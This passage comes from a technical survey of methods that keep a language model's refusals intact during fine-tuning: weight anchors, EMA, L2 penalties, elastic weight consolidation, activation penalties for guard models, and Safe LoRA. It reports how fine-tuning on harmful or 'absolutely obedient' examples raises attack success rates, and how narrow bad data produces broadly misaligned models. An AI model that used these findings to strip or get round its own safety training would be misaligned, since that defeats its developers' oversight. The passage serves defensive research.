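Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) compared several of these restraints in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly and Alpaca, the same harmless instruction sets that Qi and colleagues had used. They varied the learning rate, the batch size, the number of batches whose gradients they combined into one step, and the number of passes through the data. When a setting slowed learning, they trained for longer. They measured the attack success rate on 520 harmful requests, counting an answer as unsafe if it contained no phrase from a list of refusals. They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, a test of general instruction-following that a language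 model grades from 1 to 10. They also tried AoA, a set of ten examples that teach the model to be absolutely obedient.

| Training data and measure | Default settings | Best settings | EMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly: attack success rate | 16.0% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| Dolly: MT-Bench | 4.46 | 4.89 | 4.33 |
| Alpaca: attack success rate | 18.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% |
| Alpaca: MT-Bench | 4.98 | 4.67 | 5.38 |
| AoA: attack success rate | 45.8% | 0% | 0% |
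| AoA: MT-Bench | 3.03 | 3.03 | 4.62 |

On Dolly, better settings alone removed more than two thirds of the unsafe answers, with no loss on MT-Bench. The improvement was smaller on WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised prompts designed to get round refusals. The tuned model failed there 49 per cent of the time, down from 58, while the EMA model failed 37 per cent of the time. The tuned model's score on the collection's harmless prompts also fell from 80 to 75 per cent, so some of its safety may have come from refusing more often.

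Distance from the aligned weights does seem to be part of the problem in itself. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to a model's weights, refusals disappeared while the MT-Bench score was still declining only slowly. They also mixed the original weights back into a fine-tuned model, which lowered the attack success rate and left general performance fairly steady.

The EMA result is harder to interpret because the formula and the prose may describe different methods. The formula implies that the average does not affect how the current weights train. In that case, the share of $\theta^*$ in the average after $t$ steps is $\mu^t$. The stated default is $\mu = 0.1$, but the headline result for Dolly matches the run with $\mu = 0.25$ in a comparison of settings. Even at 0.25, the share falls to about one millionth after ten steps, so the average would be almost identical to the current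 weights and could not hold the model near its starting point. The prose, however, describes momentum updates "with the original model parameters". If that means mixing $\theta^*$ back in after every step, the method is roughly a very strong proximal pull with $\eta\lambda = \mu$. At 0.25, the model could never get further from $\theta^*$ than about three steps' worth of movement. It would be safe largely because it had barely changed, and MT-Bench would not detect this because it tests general skills that the chat model had before fine-tuning.

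The same researchers tested a plain L2 penalty, which barely reduced the attack success rate. The rate on Dolly was 14.4 per cent, against 16.0 without the penalty, and on Alpaca it stayed at 18.5. The MT-Bench scores fell to 3.81 and 4.13, so the penalty was evidently strong enough to interfere with training. This seems to contradict the penalty-only result in Lisa, but the experiments differ in the data, the use of LoRA and possibly the strength of the penalty. Kim and colleagues also report only one result per dataset. An equal pull can apparently preserve refusals when it is strong enough to stop most learning, but it is much less clear whether it can do so when it is weak enough to permit learning.

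A weight anchor can look effective merely because the run without it used steps that were too large, since an anchor and a low learning rate both reduce how far the weights move. Compared with the default settings, EMA cut the attack success rate on Dolly by 13.3 percentage points, but tuning alone cut it by 11.3 points. A fair test would tune the learning rate, batch size and training length separately for the anchored and unanchored models, then compare their safety at equal performance on the new task.

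### Could an equal pull favour the wrong kind of change?

Research on emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples, raises an objection in principle to the penalty. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful legal advice raised the share of misaligned answers to general questions from 0.1 to 25 per cent. The paper also summarises an explanation from *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues), which holds that general misalignment takes a parameter update of smaller norm than misalignment in one domain only, and is more stable.

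If that is right, an equal pull could make matters worse. The argument has four premises:

1. The model can fit the bad examples either by a narrow change, which affects only similar prompts, or by a broad one.
2. The broad change has the smaller norm for the same fit.
3. An L2 penalty depends only on the norm, so of two changes that fit equally well it favours the smaller.
4. The penalty is strong enough to influence which change the model learns, and weak enough that the model still learns one of them.

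These premises would imply that the penalty steers training toward broad misalignment. The third premise is true by definition. The fourth is more questionable than it looks, because gradient descent from $\theta^*$ already tends to find small changes without any penalty.

Suppose the training error is linear in the weights and equals 1 at $\theta^*$. A unit of movement in the broad direction reduces it by 2, and a unit in the narrow direction reduces it by 1. The loss is half the squared error. Plain gradient descent follows the steepest slope and stops at 0.4 units of broad movement and 0.2 of narrow, where the error is zero. Reaching zero error through the narrow direction alone would take a full unit of movement, or five times the squared distance. With an L2 penalty of $\lambda = 5$, training stops at 0.2 and 0.1, so the penalty halves the broad change but leaves the ratio of broad to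 narrow movement the same.

Deep networks are not linear, so the penalty could shift the mix of narrow and broad changes in them. Still, the example suggests a weaker and more plausible objection, which is that an equal pull does not steer the model toward the narrow change and would work against any method that does, such as a KL penalty that suppresses the broad change.

The first two premises are also open to doubt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that misbehaviour spreads more to some prompts than to others. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers were worse for prompts closer to the training data in the original model's internal representations, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Rewriting the same bad examples in a different format, as code instead of advice or the reverse, cut the rate of misalignment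 by about half on average. If the spread varies this much with the data, there may be no single broad change to compare with a narrow one, and which kind of change has the smaller norm could differ between datasets.

Other evidence fits the idea that the narrow change is hard to reach. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on general questions at a similar or lower training loss. So the careful tuning that preserves a model's refusals during training on harmless data may not help when the data is bad.

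No published experiment appears to have tested this conclusion. Kaczér and colleagues came closest, with an L2 penalty on the model's internal activations instead of its weights. The penalty had almost no effect. After training on the legal data, the share of misaligned answers to general questions was 26.8 per cent with the penalty and 25.3 per cent without it. After training on insecure code, it was 3.6 per cent with the penalty and 4.0 per cent without it. This is weak evidence about a weight anchor, because activations on the training prompts can stay similar while the weights move, or the reverse. A direct test would train on the same bad examples with L2 penalties of several strengths on the weights, then compare the broad misalignment of models that had learned the narrow behaviour equally well. If misalignment rose with the strength of the penalty, the objection would hold in its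 original form.

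## Elastic weight consolidation: pulling important weights harder

An equal pull on every weight gives no extra protection to the weights that refusals depend on. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead sets the strength of the pull for each weight in proportion to its Fisher information on the old task. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* so that one network could learn several tasks in turn. They liken the penalty to springs that tie the weights to their old values, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter most. A large network can do the same task equally well with many different settings of its weights, so they expect a good solution to the new task to lie close to the old one.

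### From Bayes' rule to the penalty

The derivation treats the weights as unknown quantities and the training data as evidence about them. Call the safety data $\mathcal{D}_A$ and the capability data $\mathcal{D}_B$. If the two datasets are independent given the weights, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log p(\theta\mid \mathcal{D}_A,\mathcal{D}_B) = \log p(\mathcal{D}_B\mid\theta) + \log p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}_A) + \text{constant}$$

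The first term on the right is minus the capability loss, $-\mathcal{L}_B(\theta)$. The second is the posterior after the first task, which contains everything the safety data implies about the weights, so a developer who knew it would never need that data again. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a neural network, so EWC approximates it in three steps.

1. Expand the log-posterior to second order around its peak, $\theta^*$. The slope at the peak is zero, which leaves $-\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top\Lambda\,(\theta-\theta^*)$ plus a constant. This is the logarithm of a Gaussian distribution centred on $\theta^*$. The precision matrix $\Lambda$ is large in directions where the safety data leaves little doubt about the weights.
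2. Replace $\Lambda$ with the Fisher matrix. Near a minimum of the loss the Fisher matrix equals the loss's second derivatives, but it needs only first derivatives to compute, and it can never make the penalty negative.
3. Keep only the diagonal entries $F_i$, one for each weight.

Reversing the signs turns the most probable weights into the weights with the lowest loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

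Taken strictly, the derivation determines $\lambda$. If $\mathcal{L}_B$ is a sum over examples and $F_i$ is an average over $N$ safety examples, then $\lambda = N$. In practice, developers tune $\lambda$ instead.

Two of the assumptions fit safety training badly. In RL, $\mathcal{L}_B$ is the negative expected reward, not the log-probability of any data, and safety training that ends with preference optimisation need not stop at the peak of a posterior. The expansion of KL divergence described earlier gives the same penalty without either assumption, because the divergence from the reference model is zero at $\theta^*$ however the developer arrived there. Under this derivation, $\lambda$ plays the same role as $\beta$ in an output KL penalty computed on the safety prompts.

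When the new task's loss is quadratic and the weights act independently, the fraction of the way a weight moves to the new optimum under an L2 penalty depends only on its curvature for the new task. EWC replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda F_i$, so the fraction also depends on $F_i$. A weight of curvature 9 moves 99 per cent of the way if $\lambda F_i$ is 0.1, but only 10 per cent if it is 81. EWC can therefore, in principle, hold back a change that greatly helps mathematics but weakens refusals.

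Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested this on images of handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Without a penalty, the network forgot the first order as it learned the second. Pulling every weight equally reduced the forgetting but kept the network from learning the second order properly. EWC let it learn the second order while still remembering the first. A replication by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, found much less forgetting with EWC too, along with slightly slower learning of new tasks.

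The advantage over pulling all weights equally is smaller in language models. Thorne and Vlachos fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on FEVER, where the task is to judge whether evidence supports a claim. They then trained the models further on about 700 examples designed to stop them from guessing from the claim alone.

| Further training | BERT, original task | BERT, new examples | RoBERTa, original task | RoBERTa, new examples |
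|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 74.8% | 88.1% | 78.3% |
| No penalty | 78.8% | 87.1% | 82.5% | 91.0% |
| L2 penalty | 79.9% | 86.7% | 83.1% | 91.0% |
| EWC | 82.2% | 85.1% | 85.1% | 89.6% |

EWC kept about two percentage points more of the original accuracy than L2 did, but its accuracy on the new examples was about one and a half points lower. Some of its advantage may therefore come from restraining the models more strongly, rather than from choosing the right weights to restrain.

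### The procedure for refusals

To protect refusals with EWC, a developer would take these steps:

1. Choose safety prompts. They should cover the kinds of request the model must refuse. They should also include harmless requests that merely look dangerous, if the developer wants the model to go on answering those.
2. Obtain a response to each prompt, either by sampling from the aligned model or by taking one from a dataset.
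3. For each response separately, compute the gradient of its log-probability at $\theta^*$, square every entry and add the squares to a running total. Dividing the total by the number of responses gives $F_i$ for every weight.
4. Store $F$ and a copy of $\theta^*$.
5. Train for capability with the penalty in the loss. It adds $\lambda F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)$ to the gradient of each weight.
6. Repeat the training with several values of $\lambda$, and choose between them by capability scores and by refusals on prompts that were not in the first step.

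In reasoning RL, the EWC penalty has to go into the loss, not the reward. It is the same for every attempt in a group, so if it were part of the reward, DAPO would cancel it by subtracting the group mean.

The last step takes a lot of work because good values of $\lambda$ do not carry over from one project to another. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used 400 for Atari games, and Thorne and Vlachos settled on 10 million for BERT and RoBERTa. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that 25 worked best out of five values for agents trained by RL in a physics simulator. The size of $F$ depends on the model, the loss and how the developer estimates it, and $\lambda$ has to compensate for all of these. Under plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the pull overshoots $\theta^*$ when $\eta\lambda F_i$ exceeds 1, and the overshoots grow when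 it exceeds 2. The weight with the largest $F_i$ therefore sets an upper limit on $\lambda$ for all the weights, which may leave those with small $F_i$ almost free to move.

### True and empirical Fisher information

In the second step, sampled responses give the true Fisher matrix, and recorded ones give the empirical Fisher described earlier. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not say how they computed theirs, and later researchers have used several methods. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (van de Ven, 2025) compared five of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, which a network learned two classes at a time. Each figure is the average accuracy over all the tasks at the end of training, with the best $\lambda$ for that method.

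| Fisher estimate | Labels used for each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every label, weighted by the network's probability | 84.9% |
| Exact, 500 images only | Every label, weighted by the network's probability | 84.6% |
| Sampled | One label drawn from the network's probabilities | 83.8% |
| Empirical | The recorded label | 83.3% |
| Empirical, in batches of 128 | The recorded labels | 83.4% |
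| No EWC | None | 69.5% |

Using EWC at all added about 14 percentage points, and the best estimate beat the worst by less than 2. The standard errors are about 0.7 points, so chance could account for some of that gap. The choice of estimate had a much larger effect on the $\lambda$ needed. On a simpler benchmark of handwritten digits, the batched version needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. The batched version averages the gradients of many examples before squaring the result, so positive and negative gradients cancel. If 128 independent gradients have an expected value of zero, the square of their mean is on average 1/128 of the mean of their squares. According to van de Ven, researchers probably use the batched version most, because popular software libraries make it convenient.

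Optimisers such as Adam already keep a running average of squared gradients, and *Fishers for Free* (2025) uses this average in place of $F$, which takes almost no extra computation. Weighting the pull by either one preserved old tasks significantly better than pulling all weights equally. But the running average reflects whatever data the model last trained on, so in a recipe like Olmo 3's, where safety examples are a small share of each stage, it would mostly measure importance for other skills.

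Van de Ven recommends computing the exact Fisher on fewer examples when compute is limited. This is hard for a language model, because every position has tens of thousands of possible tokens and each would need its own gradient. Sampling responses is the practical alternative, but it can underestimate the Fisher when the model refuses confidently. In the two-parameter model from earlier, the aligned model answers the harmful request 1.8 per cent of the time, yet those answers account for 98 per cent of the true Fisher information because their gradients are so large. One in six sets of 100 samples would contain no such answer, and would give an estimate about 1/55 of the true value. A developer could avoid this by computing gradients for both a refusal and a harmful answer to each prompt, then weighting them by the model's probabilities.

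### What the approximations miss

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested their estimate of weight importance by training a network on a single Atari game and adding random noise to its weights. Noise that was larger in weights with low Fisher information did less damage than the same noise spread evenly, so the Fisher diagonal does contain information about importance. They then confined the noise to changes that, by the Fisher estimate, should not affect the network's output at all. This did as much damage as the noise that was larger in low-Fisher weights. They conclude that the method underestimates the importance of certain weights.

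One way to correct for this is to restore a term from the derivation that EWC leaves out. The precision matrix $\Lambda$ also includes the curvature of the prior, which is the distribution of plausible weights before any data. Adding this curvature back as a small constant on every $F_i$ would give even the apparently unimportant weights a weak pull. The result is a mixture of EWC and the proximal L2 penalty.

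Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes a separate error, because the diagonal doesn't account for changes to two weights that cancel, as in the earlier example with overlapping prompts. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images, and approximates the whole matrix by a single vector $v$ multiplied by itself, $F \approx vv^\top$. The penalty becomes $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(v^\top\Delta\theta)^2$, which takes no more storage than the diagonal but accounts for changes that cancel in $v^\top\Delta\theta$. The approximation is exact for one prompt in the two-parameter model. Safety prompts that depend on many different directions would need more than one vector, and the paper's argument that one is enough is specific to diffusion models.

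The estimate of $F$ is also local to the weights where it was computed. Thorne and Vlachos recompute $F$ before each pass through the data, and *Balancing Plasticity and Stability* does so every 10,000 steps. A developer could also recompute $F$ while keeping $\theta^*$ fixed, but would again need safety prompts during training, and the new $F$ would describe a drifted model, as noted earlier.

No choice of estimator helps with requests that the safety prompts leave out. *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, by Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, reports a possible case of this with a related penalty. The penalty lowered the attack success rate of a model called WildGuard in most categories of harm, but raised it from 0 to 10 per cent for physical harm. The paper attributes the rise to a shortage of physical-harm prompts in the set that defined the penalty. The 10 per cent may well reflect a single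 prompt, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

The most serious problem for safety is that $F$ is small where the model refuses with confidence. To fix this, Liu and Chang propose logits reversal, which flips the sign of every logit (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) only while computing $F$. A correct answer with a probability near 1 then gets a probability near 0, so its gradient becomes large. In the two-parameter model, this changes the importance of a recorded refusal from $(1-p)^2$ to $p^2$. A refusal with probability 0.98 then has an importance of 0.96, and one with probability 0.6 has an importance of 0.36, so the best-learned refusals get the strongest protection. However, the penalty no longer approximates KL divergence. For update B, which halved the refusals, the penalty is 7.7, while the true KL divergence is 1.33.

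Reversal produced large gains in Liu and Chang's experiments. In their most favourable setting, where a model learned image classes in stages, it raised final accuracy from 5.8 to 58.9 per cent. They also trained a vision-and-language model on four tasks in turn. Its accuracy on the second task fell from about 73 per cent to 52.1 per cent with ordinary EWC and to 66.5 per cent with reversal, and both versions learned the last task equally well. An older alternative, Memory Aware Synapses, measures how strongly each weight affects the size of the logits. This avoids vanishing gradients, but Liu and Chang show that it also protects weights behind very negative logits, which barely affect the answer. Memory Aware Synapses reached 13.7 per cent in the image-class setting, compared with 58.9 per cent for reversal.

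Part of the gain may come from a stronger penalty, because reversal makes $F$ much larger, which has the same effect as raising $\lambda$. The image experiments also use PyCIL, a library in which van de Ven found the batched estimate that needs an unusually large $\lambda$. The method may not transfer well to refusals, which Liu and Chang did not test. A language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens, so reversal would push the probability of nearly every token in a recorded refusal close to zero. All the tokens would then count about equally, including the routine words that follow once the model has begun to refuse.

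### EWC with reinforcement learning

EWC has worked with RL since the start, at least in small networks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained one network on ten Atari games in random order, returning to each several times, and scored each game from 0 (random play) to 1 (human level or better). Without EWC, the scores for all ten games added up to less than 1, so the network never retained more than one game. With EWC it learned to play several, though it did not match ten separately trained networks. The network also had a few parameters reserved for each game, whereas a language model trained for reasoning would not normally have parameters reserved for refusals.

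Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters to reduce the conflict between learning to follow instructions and learning human preferences. Their method splits the data for each goal into parts and alternates between the two goals. In each phase, a penalty pulls the weights toward where the previous phase left them. The preference phases used either PPO, a standard RL algorithm, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which involves no RL. The PPO version adds the weight penalty to its usual output KL penalty.

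Wang and colleagues found the Fisher matrix too expensive and replaced it with the size of earlier changes. For each block of weights $i$, $C_i$ is the average squared change during the previous kind of training, and the importance is

$$F_i = F_{\max}\,\frac{e^{C_i}}{\sum_j e^{C_j}}$$

This method assumes that the blocks that moved most while the model learned a skill matter most to that skill. It could overlook weights that pretraining had already set correctly, which may be essential even though they didn't move.

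The formula may give every block almost the same importance. In the dialogue experiment, instruction training takes about 470 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. An optimiser such as Adam moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so no weight can move much more than 0.005. The square of that is about 0.00002, so every $e^{C_i}$ is within a few parts in 100,000 of 1. Unless the code rescales $C_i$, the penalty pulls on every block almost equally.

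The main measure was a win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. With PPO and the 7-billion-parameter model, hybrid training raised it from 63.8 to 72.5 per cent on summarisation and from 55.6 to 57.1 per cent on dialogue. Those figures combine the effects of alternation and the penalty. Wang and colleagues separated the two only with DPO, on the dialogue validation set:

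| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 53.8% |
| Alternation only | 54.8% |
| Penalty only | 56.9% |
| Both | 60.1% |

The penalty therefore helps, but weighting it by importance may not. In another DPO comparison, the original Fisher-based EWC reached 58.3 per cent and the lower-compute version 58.1. If the lower-compute version does penalize changes to all weights almost equally, the Fisher information added almost nothing here.

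The experiment provides little evidence about safety, because Wang and colleagues were protecting the model's ability to follow instructions. Their closest measure of safety was a human rating of toxicity for the 13-billion-parameter model, where higher scores mean less toxic answers. The model scored 8.87 after ordinary PPO training and 8.48 after the hybrid method, about the same as after instruction training alone.

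### Penalties for safety in supervised fine-tuning

Two other projects do aim at safety, but they use only supervised fine-tuning, and neither applies ordinary EWC. Das, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, call their method AlignGuard-LoRA. It computes an empirical Fisher matrix $F$ and finds the directions with the largest eigenvalues, along which the loss is most sensitive. A projection $P_A$ onto those directions splits the LoRA update into an alignment-critical part, $\Delta W_A = P_A(AB)$, and a remainder for the new task. The training loss then includes

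$$\lambda_A\,\big\|F^{1/2}\Delta W_A\big\|^2$$

If the sensitivities in two directions are 9 and 1, a change in the first is penalised nine times as much as an equal change in the second. Further terms stabilise the remainder and discourage overlap between the two parts.

Das and colleagues tested Llama 3 on DriftCheck, their own set of 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe prompts. They report that their method reduced loss of alignment by up to 50 per cent compared with standard LoRA or full fine-tuning, and scored within a few points of full fine-tuning on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. They also report that every component of the method contributes.

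However, they compute $F$ from the loss on the new task, not from safety prompts. Its largest eigenvalues therefore correspond to the directions in which the new task's gradients are largest, whether or not refusals depend on those directions. Das and colleagues defend the choice with an experiment in which even small updates along these directions significantly reduced refusals. This shows that the directions affect refusals, but not that they affect refusals more than they affect the skill the model is supposed to learn. The penalty may work partly by slowing learning in general, much like a lower learning rate.

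Hossain and colleagues studied guard models, classifiers that screen prompts for other AI systems. They fine-tuned three on 2,000 examples from Alpaca, the harmless instruction set that damaged refusals in earlier experiments. The refusal rate of one, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.0-2B, fell from 85 per cent to 0. When they added their penalty to the training loss, the rate fell to 75 per cent instead.

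The penalty acts on activations, the values a network's layers compute as it processes a prompt. At several layers, Hossain and colleagues find 32 directions in which activations differ most between and within sets of harmful and harmless prompts. During fine-tuning, they penalise movement along these directions away from the original model's activations on the same prompts. They weight each direction by what they call Fisher information, but compute it as the average squared activation along that direction, without using gradients. A direction with large activations therefore gets a large weight even if it has little effect on the output. They also adjust $\lambda$ during training, raising it when the task and penalty gradients point in opposite directions.

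The headline result is based on 20 harmful prompts, so 85 and 75 per cent are 17 and 15 refusals. The fine-tuned model did not comply with any of the 20 requests either, because all its answers were off-topic or incoherent. Its activations for harmful and harmless prompts had also become practically identical. This looks more like a general breakdown than a loss of safety alone. Refusal is also an awkward measure for guard models, which are designed to classify prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B refused only 5 per cent of the prompts before fine-tuning and 15 per cent after.

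The evidence from WildGuard is stronger, because it covers four public benchmarks and another guard model judged the answers. Ordinary fine-tuning raised WildGuard's attack success rate from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent, while fine-tuning with the penalty lowered it to 3.6 per cent. Hossain and colleagues did not report results for an unweighted version, so the improvement could come from holding the activations in place rather than from the weighting. Their method also runs safety prompts through both models throughout training, which EWC's stored $F$ was meant to avoid.

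## Projecting low-rank updates: Safe LoRA and its variants

The proximal L2 penalty and EWC both add a term to the training loss, so a developer has to choose them before capability training starts. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) leaves training unchanged and edits the resulting weights afterwards. It computes the edit from the weights of the aligned model and its base model, which developers of open models usually release together. The edit itself needs no safety prompts or further training.

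### Editing the update one matrix at a time

LoRA learns a separate correction $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix that it adapts. For each of these matrices, Safe LoRA takes four steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's weights to get the alignment matrix, $V = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}}$.
2. Compute the projector $\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$.
3. Multiply the update by the projector, and measure how similar the result is to the original update:

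$$s = \frac{\langle \Delta W,\ \hat C\Delta W\rangle_F}{\|\Delta W\|_F\,\|\hat C\Delta W\|_F}$$

4. If $s$ is below a threshold $\tau$, replace $\Delta W$ with $\hat C\Delta W$. Otherwise leave the update alone.

The inner product in the third step multiplies two matrices entry by entry and sums the results, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score $s$ is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two updates.

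When a layer receives an input $x$, the update adds $\Delta W x$ to its output. Alignment training added $Vx$, so it could only have changed the layer's output along directions spanned by the columns of $V$. Multiplying the update by $\hat C$ keeps the part of $\Delta W x$ that lies along those directions and deletes the rest. Safe LoRA projects updates onto these directions, rather than away from them, because Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning damages safety by departing from the alignment matrix.

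With a true projector, the score $s$ is the length of the retained part of the update divided by the length of the whole update. A score of 0.35 therefore means that about 12 per cent of the update's squared length lies along the alignment directions.

However, a projection treats forward and backward movement along a direction the same way. Suppose fine-tuning exactly undoes alignment training, so that $\Delta W = -V$ and the matrix returns to its base-model values. This update lies entirely within the column space of $V$, so it gets a score of 1, and applying the projector would not change it anyway. Safe LoRA therefore cannot stop the one update certain to remove everything the matrix learned in alignment training. It can only work if fine-tuning damages safety in some other way.

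### How many matrices to project

Hsu and colleagues adapted only the query and value matrices in the attention layers, 64 matrices for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After one fine-tuning run, Safe LoRA with $\tau = 0.35$ projected 7 of them, or 11 per cent. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they had to project about 35 per cent of the matrices, which they attribute to the model's weaker alignment. After training on purely harmful data, they projected every matrix.

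They also projected more matrices as the share of harmful examples rose: 7 at 10 per cent, 18 at 30 per cent and 34 at 50 per cent. A developer who does not know how much of the data is harmful would have to try several thresholds and measure safety at each, which requires safety data even though the projection itself does not. A threshold that works for one model may also do nothing for another. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) tried a threshold of 0.35 on newer models and found that it projected very few matrices and made almost no difference.

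### Results on Llama-2 and Llama-3

The experiments used three training datasets. Alpaca contains harmless instructions, PureBad contains 100 harmful examples, and Dialog Summary contains 1,000 conversations with summaries, to which the researchers added the PureBad examples. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no phrase from a list of refusals. ROUGE-1 measures how much the words of a summary overlap with those of a reference summary.

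| Model and data | Measure | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, PureBad | Attack success rate | 3.03% | 95.76% | 3.03% |
| | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 4.54 | 6.34 |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | Attack success rate | 3.03% | 86.67% | 6.67% |
| | MT-Bench | 6.31 | 5.06 | 5.62 |
| Llama-2, Dialog Summary with harmful examples | Attack success rate | 3.03% | 45.45% | 8.79% |
| | ROUGE-1 | 34% | 50.66% | 49.79% |
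| Llama-3, PureBad | Attack success rate | 7.27% | 94.85% | 6.36% |
| | MT-Bench | 5.18 | 5.85 | 5.05 |
| Llama-3, Dialog Summary with harmful examples | Attack success rate | 6.36% | 20.61% | 10.30% |
| | ROUGE-1 | 28.66% | 49.37% | 49.04% |

The PureBad results are the least informative about anchoring, although they look the most impressive. A developer gains nothing from training on 100 harmful examples, so the best response would be to discard the update. Safe LoRA gave Llama-2 the same attack success rate as the untouched model and almost the same MT-Bench score, so discarding the update would have had nearly the same effect.

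Dialog Summary is a better test because the model has something useful to learn. Safe LoRA removed most of the unsafe answers from Llama-2 and lost less than one point of ROUGE-1. When Hsu and colleagues left out the harmful examples, ordinary LoRA still raised the attack success rate to 9.70 per cent. Safe LoRA lowered it to 3.94 per cent and scored slightly higher on ROUGE-1, at 50.96 per cent against 49.57 for ordinary LoRA. This run comes closest to ordinary capability training, though Safe LoRA had little damage to repair.

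The Alpaca result involves harmless data and much greater damage. The attack success rate of 86.67 per cent probably exaggerates that damage, because it counts every answer without a refusal phrase. When GPT-4 rated the same model's answers for harm from 1 to 5, the average was 2.25, compared with 4.66 after training on PureBad. Safe LoRA lowered the Alpaca average to 1.09, close to the original model's 1.058, so the improvement does not depend on the phrase list alone. Hsu and colleagues left out Llama-3's Alpaca results because, at a suitable learning rate, training raised the attack success rate by only about 3 per cent.

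Safe LoRA was less successful with Gemma, Google's open model. On Dialog Summary with harmful examples, it reduced the attack success rate from 93.33 to 32.42 per cent and ROUGE-1 from 49.95 to 46.49 per cent. Adding safety examples to the training data left the attack success rate at 90.61 per cent, but the researchers added only ten, a tenth of the number of harmful examples. The same ten examples held Llama-2's rate to 1.21 per cent on PureBad, but the rate was 80 per cent when they were mixed with some 50,000 Alpaca examples. The comparison favours Safe LoRA on large datasets because the number of safety examples did not grow with the data.

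### The exact projector should change nothing

The formula for $\hat C$ is the standard projector onto the columns of a matrix, but it has an awkward consequence for a square one. In Llama-2-7B, the query and value matrices have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. If $V$ has full rank, meaning that none of its columns is a combination of the others, then $V$ has an inverse and

$$\hat C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top = V\,V^{-1}(V^\top)^{-1}V^\top = I$$

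The projector is the identity matrix because the columns of a full-rank $V$ span every possible output direction. Projection therefore leaves the update unchanged ($\hat C\Delta W = \Delta W$). For example, if $V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.1 and 0.01, the formula gives the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix. The similarity score is 1 for every update, so no threshold would select a layer.

If $V$ does not have full rank, $V^\top V$ has no inverse and the formula is undefined. A developer could use the pseudo-inverse instead, which gives a proper projector onto the column space of $V$.

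Yet Hsu and colleagues report that the exact projector lowered Llama-2's average harm rating from 4.66 to 1.18 after fine-tuning on PureBad, which the identity matrix could not have done. Alignment training may have left $V$ with low rank, or with many singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its main directions) so small that the software treated them as zero. Rounding errors in the inversion could also have produced a matrix that was not the identity. Hsu and colleagues do not state the rank of $V$ or explain the result, so it is unclear what the exact projector removed.

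### How much of the benefit comes from shrinking the update?

Computing $\hat C$ took 2.17 seconds, so Hsu and colleagues replaced it with a version that took 0.0086 seconds:

$$C = \frac{VV^\top}{\|V\|_F}$$

They call this an approximation and use it for their main results. On PureBad it outperformed the exact projector, with a harm rating of 1.055 versus 1.18 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34 versus 5.96.

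But $C$ is not a projector, which would multiply each direction by either 1 or 0. Instead, $C$ multiplies the $i$th output direction of $V$ by $\sigma_i^2/\|V\|_F$, where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$th singular value of $V$. With $V = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 0.01)$, $\|V\|_F$ is about 0.1005, so $C$ multiplies the two directions by about 0.1 and 0.001. It weakens the second direction much more than the first, as intended, but it also removes 90 per cent of the update along the first direction, which it is supposed to preserve.

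The factors also depend on how far alignment training moved the weights. Doubling $V$ doubles $C$ but would not change a projector. For a square matrix with $n$ rows, the factors add up to $\|V\|_F$, so their average is $\|V\|_F/n$, which is the root-mean-square size of the entries in $V$. If alignment training changed a typical weight by 0.001, the average factor is 0.001.

In a matrix of Llama-2's size, an update with no particular relation to $V$ would then shrink to between 0.1 per cent of its original length (if $V$ acts equally strongly in all directions) and 6.4 per cent (if $V$ acts in only one). An update along the strongest directions of $V$ would shrink less and could even grow, but multiplying by $C$ should nearly delete most updates.

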